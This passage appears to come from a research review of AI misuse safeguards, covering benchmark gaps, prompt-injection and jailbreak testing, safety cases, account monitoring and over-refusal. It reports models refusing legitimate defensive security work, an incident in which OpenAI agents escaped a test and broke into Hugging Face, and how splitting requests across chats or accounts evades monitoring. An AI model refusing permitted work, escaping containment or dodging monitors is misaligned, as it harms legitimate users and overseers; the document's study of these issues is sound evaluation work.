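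The number of benchmarks for a risk is a poor measure of how thoroughly they test it. Seven benchmarks cover memory, but the six devoted to it all test what happens when an attacker plants something in the agent's data. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which could happen in ordinary use without an attacker. All nine benchmarks for groups of agents use simulated settings and a limited set of tools. Of the 40 benchmarks in the whole collection, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on them.

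Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the models would rank similarly on each. AgentHarm covers harmful tasks requested by a user, AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench covers agents that break rules under pressure to hit a target. Eleven models had results on all four.

They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*. For *m* rankings of *n* models, you add up each model's ranks to get its total, *R*, and then calculate how much the totals vary around their average, *R̄*:

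*W* = 12 Σ (*R* − *R̄*)² ÷ (*m*² (*n*³ − *n*))

*W* ranges from 0, when high ranks on one benchmark cancel out low ranks on another and the totals are equal, to 1, when all the rankings are identical and the totals are as far apart as they can be. The study's *W* was 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, and would give at least 0.10 about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.94). The study therefore found no sign that models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others.

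This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ten of the eleven models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranked them. We also wouldn't necessarily expect tests of different risks to agree.

The AgentDojo scores are also somewhat suspect. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, but they supposedly obeyed the planted instructions in every AgentDojo run. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 supposedly obeyed them in 97%. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection ran AgentDojo's attacks with its own agent software, and the newer Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 obeyed the planted instructions in 0.0% and 0.1% of runs. Newer models and different software may explain the lower rates, but so might a scoring mistake. If Li and colleagues reversed the AgentDojo scores, the strongest disagreement they found between two benchmarks would become agreement.

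That doubt doesn't affect one comparison. GPT-OSS-120B obeyed none of InjecAgent's planted instructions and half of AgentDojo's, and the AgentDojo figure would be the same if the scores were reversed. Both benchmarks cover the same two cells in Iyer and colleagues' grid, so a developer that ran only InjecAgent could mark those cells as tested and safe and be badly wrong about one or both.

### Tests built from the stages of an attack

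Testers can also choose test items by starting with what an attacker has to do. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) do this for biological weapons in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. Their five-level framework divides an attack into broad categories of activity, each category into elements, and each element into tasks. For each task, they write the questions an attacker would need to answer, then turn those questions into prompts for a model. Every prompt belongs to a task, so testers can add up the results at any level.

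Older tests are mostly long lists of questions about dangerous biology. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model could fail 75% of such a list and still be dangerous if its answers to the other 25% together explain how to complete one important task. Also, if 20 of the questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, a small change in the model can move the score a lot without changing the risk much.

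They also think older lists pay too little attention to the parts of an attack that involve no biology and to unskilled attackers, who are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model's help. They report that models gave a great deal of operational help in earlier experiments, but they can't describe those experiments for security reasons. The claim is hard to evaluate without details, but it fits the results on planning violence. Their test design comes closer than the others covered here to including logistics from the start.

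The framework's first version is a pilot that covers only bacterial threats. It describes the structure of a test but reports no results for any model. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) objects that the framework is still organised around separate tasks, without a view of the attack as a whole or a scale for how serious an answer is. The framework partly meets the first objection by grouping tasks into elements and categories, but it doesn't show how success at one stage affects the next.

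*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do biological work, recommends choosing tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that testers can estimate a model's ability to complete the whole pathway. A small calculation shows why an average is not enough. Suppose an attack has five stages, an attacker needs the model's help with each, and success at each stage is independent of success at the others.

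| Chance that the model gives enough help at each stage | Average | Chance of help with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 5% | 80% | 5% |

The averages are fairly close, but the first model is about twelve times as likely to help with the whole attack. This is a reason to concentrate safeguards on the stages where attackers most need help. But someone who can get past the hard stage another way, perhaps with a different model or a skilled partner, would find the second model more useful than the first.

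Reflection published a test of this kind for Beam, its first open-weight model. The security company Gray Swan wrote scenarios in which an imagined attacker is stuck at one of 16 kinds of stage in a biological attack. An AI attacker called Shade then tried up to 200 times in each scenario to get help from the model. A judge scored the answers on weighted criteria, and an attempt succeeded if it earned at least 13 of 18 points. An answer that earned 12 points, two-thirds of the total, therefore still counted as safe.

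The report measures both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can be very different. If each attempt has a chance *a* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>200</sup>. With *a* at only 0.3%, that is 45%. Beam's results fit this pattern. Attempts rarely succeeded in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, influence operations or general harmful content. Yet Shade eventually succeeded at least once in most scenarios in the last three areas, and in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios.

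The test puts the model under heavy pressure, so its results are about robustness. Testers could also use it to find coverage gaps by running the same scenarios with a single plain request and seeing which stages the model fails to protect. However, Reflection summarises its findings by subject, not by stage, and the number of scenarios per stage is uneven. The size of the test is also unclear, because the report gives a total of 50 biological scenarios but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150.

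### How much a clean result proves

Dividing a test into stages or cells leaves fewer prompts for each. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,200 harmful prompts and it refuses all of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are a random sample, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

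*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 1,200 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.25%. But if the prompts cover 15 misuse categories and four request types, there are 60 cells with 20 prompts in each, and the limit for any one cell is about 14%. The model could fail 14% of the time when people ask for help planning a fraud, never fail in the other 59 cells, and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.23%.

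| Prompts, with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

To bring the limit down to 1% in every cell, the tester would need 299 prompts in each, or nearly 18,000 in all. The 14% limit applies to one cell at a time, so to be 95% confident about all 60 cells at once, the tester would have to accept a limit of about 30%.

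The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that belong in each cell. But there is no list of all possible requests to sample from, so people write the prompts they think of. These may also be variations on a few ideas. If the 20 prompts are four scenarios in five wordings each, and a model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the tester has only four independent results and the limit rises to 53%. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, records which prompts share a scenario and groups them when it calculates the uncertainty. Grouping gives a more realistic range, but only writing more scenarios can narrow it.

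Reflection's test suite is similar to this example. It also has 60 cells (15 harm categories at four levels, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful), with 15 single-message prompts in each cell. A perfect result in one cell would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. Reflection ran every prompt three times, which shows how consistent the model is but doesn't add new requests. The suite also includes 40 longer conversations per category, so it tests more than these cells. However, its levels sort requests by how harmful they are, not by the kind of help requested.

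For agents, the suite covers only 11 of the 15 categories. Reflection left out cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because they are hard to simulate realistically and partly because it tests them elsewhere. The results for the 11 categories show, as the matched chat and tool tests did, that the setting of a request can matter as much as its subject. Beam never took the harmful action when it had to continue from a fixed point in a task, but it went along with 14.5% of tasks in which a simulated user pressed it over several turns. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 0.6% to 52.7% on the same two tests.

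The choice of prompts and marking rules can matter more than sampling error, so a single test's result can look more certain than it is. Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful biological requests in Reflection's suite. It refused only 64.6% in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test with 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. The prompts to refuse include legitimate but risky research that *BioTIER* would allow only for verified scientists, so a developer with a more permissive policy would get a lower score. But Beam refused slightly fewer of the most dangerous requests (62.9%), so permissiveness about legitimate research can't fully explain Beam's result.

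### From test results to decisions

A developer still has to decide whether a set of results is good enough to release a model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to do this using a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT to write an example for a hypothetical developer.

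The developer first has red teams attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort an attacker would need, which could include the expert time spent finding a jailbreak. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so the example explains how to test them separately and combine the results. The developer then puts the estimate into an uplift model, along with tests of the AI's capabilities and assumptions about who might attack. The uplift model estimates how many people the added effort would deter and how much risk remains. If the risk is below a limit that the developer set in advance, the developer can release the AI.

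After release, the developer keeps measuring the risk, for example by paying people who report new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk rises above the limit, the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access. This is much better than publishing a refusal rate and leaving readers to interpret it, because the developer has to say beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

The weak point is the estimate of effort, which applies only to the routes that the red team tried. Suppose breaking the safeguards on biology takes 40 hours, but the model helps plan a shooting when someone asks in plain words. A safety case for biology could be sound without covering the shooting. Someone with no particular weapon in mind can choose whichever route takes the least effort, so the developer would need an estimate for the least protected category as well as the most dangerous one. Within a single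 attack, however, the best-defended stage can matter most, because a person who needs help with every stage has to get past it.

Test results also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer show what new models can do that older ones couldn't. The paper measures capability, but an uplift model relies on those measurements. The same can happen to refusal tests. Once every new model refuses the old prompts, a cell may still count as covered although its prompts no longer reveal differences between models.

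Outsiders can check an argument of this kind only if the developer reports its tests properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for doing so, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and its checklist has six parts:

| Part | An example of what the developer should report |
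|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability |
| Design and marking | The number of test items and how graders scored them |
| How testers ran the model | The exact version and which safeguards were active |
| The model's performance | Averages, uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such figure |
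| Interpretation | What evidence would prove the conclusion wrong |

The question about active safeguards is particularly useful because testing a model only with its safeguards on can make it look incapable when it is refusing. What the model can do after a jailbreak would then come as a surprise. If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

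The standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a developer could follow it fully with a narrow benchmark. It would also need some changes for refusal tests. The checklist includes the number of items in a test, but not how they divide between kinds of help. In the example above, a developer could therefore report 1,200 prompts, no failures and an upper limit of 0.25% without disclosing that each cell had only 20 prompts. A table of the number of prompts and failures in each cell would show readers where the evidence is thin, and adding it would take the developer almost no work.

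### Looking for gaps that are not on the list

All the methods so far start from a list that someone wrote. Marshall and colleagues had fifteen specialists write prompts, then checked whether the prompts covered every theme, type of organism or toxin, and style of request. Where something was missing, the specialists wrote more. Most benchmarks would benefit from this kind of check, but it can only find gaps within the categories already on the list.

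Red teams can look further because they don't have to follow a fixed script, so an expert who gets an unexpected answer can follow it up at once. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks partly by its use in exploring new risks. How much red teams explore depends on their instructions. Reflection paid for 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming on 13 named categories, or about 115 hours each if the red teams divided their time evenly. Fraud and hate speech are missing from the 13, although Reflection's own test suite includes both. Gray Swan's scenarios tested some fraud, but comparing a developer's lists with each other is still an easy way to find possible gaps.

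Automated red-teaming produces many more prompts. For one part of Beam's safety training, Reflection repeatedly trained a model, generated prompts that made it give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, and added those prompts to the training data. This is an efficient way to find failures close to those already known. But Reflection took the goals for its internal attacks from its safety policy, so they were unlikely to include a kind of harm that the policy leaves out. Training data generated from written rules has the same limitation. Telling a generator to write requests for every combination of category and kind of help would at least cover the combinations that people tend to forget.

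Real traffic doesn't depend on a predefined list, but harmful conversations are rare in it. If one conversation in 100,000 involves planning violence, a random sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reflection ran Beam on a sample of that size from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the model refused 2.3% of the prompts. This was a sensible check for over-refusal, but it could reveal little about coverage gaps because WildChat's makers had removed toxic prompts and Reflection kept only single English messages.

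To find gaps, reviewers would do better to start with accounts that have already raised suspicion and look for requests that the model answered. Anthropic discovered this way that its safeguards for conventional weapons were too weak. But as with all records of misuse, reviewers see only users whom some safeguard has detected.

A grid can show gaps only within the categories someone has already listed. This is why the MITRE catalogue could contain every technique in an espionage campaign but omit the way an agent connected them. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. As far as they know, nobody who designs these benchmarks has planned a biological attack, and a real attacker may be more motivated than they are to find an unusual route.

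Testers can estimate how many gaps they have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's gaps, which suggests that it finds about half of all gaps, so the total should be around 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five. Biologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but red teams that have read the same papers and worked from the same policy will tend to find and miss the same gaps, so the true total is probably higher.

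## Ways of closing the gaps and what they cost

Once testers have found a gap, the most direct fix is to write the missing training examples. Other fixes change what the safeguards examine or who can use the model. Any of these fixes can also interfere with legitimate work, which limits how far a developer can take them.

### Adding the missing examples

Zhang and colleagues built AgentAlign to supply examples of harmful requests made to agents, which ordinary safety data lack. They started with 42 general abilities, such as searching the web or managing files, and 64 narrow kinds of harm. A language model proposed sequences of up to five abilities that could cause each kind of harm, and the researchers checked the sequences by hand and kept 240.

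Many such sequences could also serve a harmless purpose. Finding addresses, saving them in a file and emailing each one could be a way to run a scam or send a club newsletter. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model write harmful and harmless requests from the sequences, and added harmless requests that look suspicious, such as requests for security testing. They also simulated several interchangeable tools for each ability to make the requests more varied. With three tools per ability, a four-step sequence has 3⁴ = 81 versions.

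Mistral Large, a model that almost never refused such tasks, then tried to carry out the requests, which let the researchers drop any that lacked necessary details. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests. For the harmless ones, the training examples were records of Mistral Large doing the tasks. Adding about 4,000 examples from existing tool-use datasets brought the total to 18,749.

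Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on these data and tested them on 176 harmful and 176 harmless requests from AgentHarm. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. Functionary is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its makers had already trained to use tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Score on harmless tasks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
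| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 0.0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

These are large gains for a fairly small dataset. Two of the models also got better at harmless tasks, probably because they had learned from a stronger model's work. But Functionary now refused one harmless request in eight. When Zhang and colleagues left out the harmless examples they had generated, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%, so filling a gap with refusals alone is likely to damage the model.

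Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised the trained Qwen model's refusal rate on them from 85.8% to 97.2%, but it also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 5.7% to 29.0%.

AgentAlign fills the gap for openly malicious agent tasks but probably does less for planning and logistics. To keep harmful and harmless requests distinct, Zhang and colleagues used a model to check each harmful request for an innocent reading and each harmless one for a harmful reading. A request for a timetable nearly always has an innocent reading, so this check would tend to remove it. The data also contain no users who add information partway through a task, as people do when they want operational support. The AgentHarm benchmark resembles the training data, with explicit requests and simulated tools. Anthropic's experiments with training on reasons suggest that a good score on a test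 similar to the training data may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for answers that are both safe and helpful. The method doesn't need an example of every kind of request. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

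Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They also found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time, and rated a third fewer of them as clearly unsafe.

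Safe completion improves helpfulness much more than it improves safety. In the automated grading, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was about as safe as the refusal-trained model and more helpful.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, gave safe answers more often than the refusal-trained o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is also a newer and more capable model, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the training method.

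Making a model's failures milder helps with coverage gaps, because a vague answer does less damage when the model misses the harm in a request. This works less well for agents, because an action such as a bank transfer can't be kept general the way a description of car theft can. An agent could instead draft the payment and leave the user to send it, which adds a step for the user but still provides most of the help.

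Later work has kept the idea of a useful partial answer. OpenAI reports that Astra handles difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the improvement did not come from refusing more. It extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the context. This is closer to what planning requests need, though the announcement gives no separate figure for planning requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has the narrower aim of adding explanations and constructive alternatives to responses without changing what the model refuses. Users may find that less frustrating, but it can't close a gap in which the model fails to refuse.

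### Watching conversations and accounts

Monitoring can add up weak evidence from several requests, either within one conversation or across a whole account.

Suppose a monitoring system looks for people who pose as a charity to defraud pensioners. For each request, the system estimates the ratio of the request's frequency among these fraudsters to its frequency among everyone else. It multiplies these ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100.

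| Request | Times as common among fraudsters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find clubs for retired people | 2 | 2 |
| Write a friendly letter from a charity's treasurer | 3 | 6 |
| Tell donors about a new bank account | 4 | 24 |
| Plan a week of phone calls to donors | 2 | 48 |
| Reassure a donor whose bank has questioned a payment | 5 | 240 |

No single request scores above 5, which is well below the alarm threshold, so checking each message separately would not trigger the alarm. The combined score exceeds the threshold on the fifth request. If the user had opened a new chat for each request, only account-level monitoring would have detected the pattern, and if the user had also used a different account for each of the five, that monitoring would have missed it too.

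The alarm is still weak evidence, which can justify a closer look at an account but hardly a ban. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a fraudster, only about 2% of accounts that score 240 would be fraudulent. The true share may be lower, because multiplying the estimates treats the five requests as independent, and a real charity treasurer might well make all five as part of the same job.

On a large service, even taking a closer look at flagged accounts is a lot of work. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to fraudsters. If its monitoring flags 80% of the fraudsters and 0.1% of everyone else each month, it will flag 8,000 fraudsters and about 100,000 innocent people. At ten minutes an account, reviewing them would take 18,000 hours a month, or about 120 full-time staff, who would spend most of that time reading innocent people's conversations.

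Monitoring also requires the developer to keep conversations it might otherwise delete. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. Since Fable 5, the company has kept all traffic on its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult. Some hold privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see.

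To address this, Anthropic lets these customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Its automated systems still look for serious misuse but send warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. According to *Covered Models*, which describes the policy as of November 2026, Anthropic is introducing this in phases and temporarily lets eligible customers use the models with no data retention.

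The arrangement suits a bank that is worried about a stolen login or a dishonest employee. It would be a poor safeguard against a company that is itself committing fraud, like the dating-app business in Anthropic's misuse records, so its usefulness depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts. The teenager in Finland spent months on his plan, and a 30-day window would show only part of an operation that slow. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how much safety the company gains from the loss of privacy.

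### Verified access and weaker models

Developers can avoid some guesswork about intent by checking who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was moving from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses them, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request vary with the user's level of access. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The ordinary model either flags the request or declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks which software versions are affected. For a verified defender, the model writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live system, which requires a third level of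 access with stricter checks. OpenAI requires defenders with this kind of access to use phishing-resistant logins, which is sensible because a stolen account would come with the owner's permissions.

OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In testing reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for the Red tier, 95%. Axios describes the Blue version as Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, so most of the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training. Removing system-level guardrails may therefore help defenders very little if the model has learned to refuse the same work. OpenAI's later figure for Astra under Daybreak Blue, 92%, comes from a different test,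 but it suggests that a tier's name is a poor guide to what it allows.

Verification is much less useful for ordinary planning than for security work. A penetration tester can show proof of employment or a professional record, but there are no credentials for everyday questions such as train times. Verified users can also misuse their access, so OpenAI combines verification with monitoring and continues to block activities such as stealing passwords.

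The other way to limit access is to send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, these requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Users lost less than they would have from a refusal because they still got an answer from a capable model.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber classifiers to cover exploiting software flaws as well as other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance and lateral movement, which was the best predictor of high-risk accounts in Anthropic's misuse records. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about planning a cyberattack, developing exploits or evading defences, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that a developer can cover planning within a subject it cares about. But the test did not include long conversations,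 and AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

Routing lowers the risk only to the level of the weaker model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so an attacker can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give. The weaker model also has to improve over time for the product to stay useful. By August, Fable 5 was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model.

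Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists were affected more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries so that it could release the model sooner for everyone else. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules to list more harmless uses in detail as allowed, retrained it, and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

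The 85% reduction shows that much of the original burden was avoidable, but not whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no rate. Security work remains heavily restricted. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, although the model can help with routine tasks.

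### How often safeguards block defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) measured how refusals hinder people with a legitimate purpose. The study analysed 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rate varied more by task, at 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

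The models refused more often when students said their work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement like "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't. The rate reached 50.0% when a request contained both such a statement and attack-related words. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat these statements as a sign of a jailbreak, since attackers also falsely claim authority.

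Students may also have mentioned their authority more often when asking for riskier things. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authority and resubmitted the requests, which lowered the refusal rate on the same tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Judging by the published rates, fewer than 150 requests mentioned authorisation, so the drop is only about 11 refusals. Some of the refused requests might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

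The study counts vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. This is reasonable because neither helps a student under attack, but it makes the study's rates hard to compare with stricter counts. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising defensive work or may refuse more. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that test covered inappropriate requests and provides little evidence of how often either model refuses legitimate ones.

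A model can't verify a typed claim of authority, so it could reasonably give the claim little weight. But treating the claim as grounds for suspicion punishes people for being open about their work. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) proposes that authorisation should come from the system around the model instead of the user's message, which is roughly how verified access works.

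Verified access helps only if people have arranged it before they need it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew which model was responsible, says the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

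Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, cites this case as an example of what it calls the "safety penalty". It argues that refusals slow defenders down, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. It advises organisations to measure how often their models refuse and to have an alternative ready. Cisco sells security products and computing infrastructure, so Talos has a commercial interest in what defenders buy. Talos also says that switching models delayed the response, which Hugging Face does not mention in its own account.

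The advice to keep a tested alternative is still sound. SANS, which trains security professionals, also gives it and points out that a process for requesting an exception is no substitute during an attack. The claim that attackers face no penalty goes too far. Hundreds of people in Anthropic's records chose to misuse Claude despite its safeguards, which suggests that they found the open alternatives less useful or less convenient. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

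Blocked users can also switch to models that the developer has less control over. A security specialist quoted by SC Media still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code. If many customers moved to open-weight models for the same reason, the developer's account monitoring would no longer cover them, including any who later did something harmful.

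### Why refusal cannot cover all planning

The cost of over-refusal is easier to accept for some requests than for others. Suppose a share *p* of the people who make a request intend harm. Refusing one of them prevents harm worth *b* on average, and refusing anyone else costs that person *c*. Refusal does more good than harm when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

or, put another way, when *b* ÷ *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. In the earlier example of travel schedules, 100 of 100 million users were planning violence, so *b* has to be about a million times *c*. Among users who had also written that they wanted to hurt someone, there were 50 planners and about 10,000 others. For that group, *b* has to be only 200 times *c*.

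Suppose, as rough figures, that an attack does $10 million of harm, that refusing to supply a schedule stops one planner in 1,000, and that a needless refusal costs a user $1 in time and annoyance. Each refusal of a planner then prevents $10,000 of harm on average. That is far below the $1 million needed to justify refusing everyone, but 50 times the $200 needed to justify refusing users who have stated a violent purpose.

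The result depends on the chance that refusal stops the person, which is probably higher for technical help than for a train schedule that anyone can find on a railway website. Refusing planning requests therefore tends to bring little benefit while affecting a very large number of innocent users.

Better training can help a model notice a stated violent purpose more reliably, and developers should train for this because the case for refusing is strong when the purpose is stated. When the purpose appears nowhere in the conversation, training can't make refusal worthwhile. Developers then have to rely on other evidence, such as the account's history or a warning from another company, and some people planning violence will still get the schedule they ask for.
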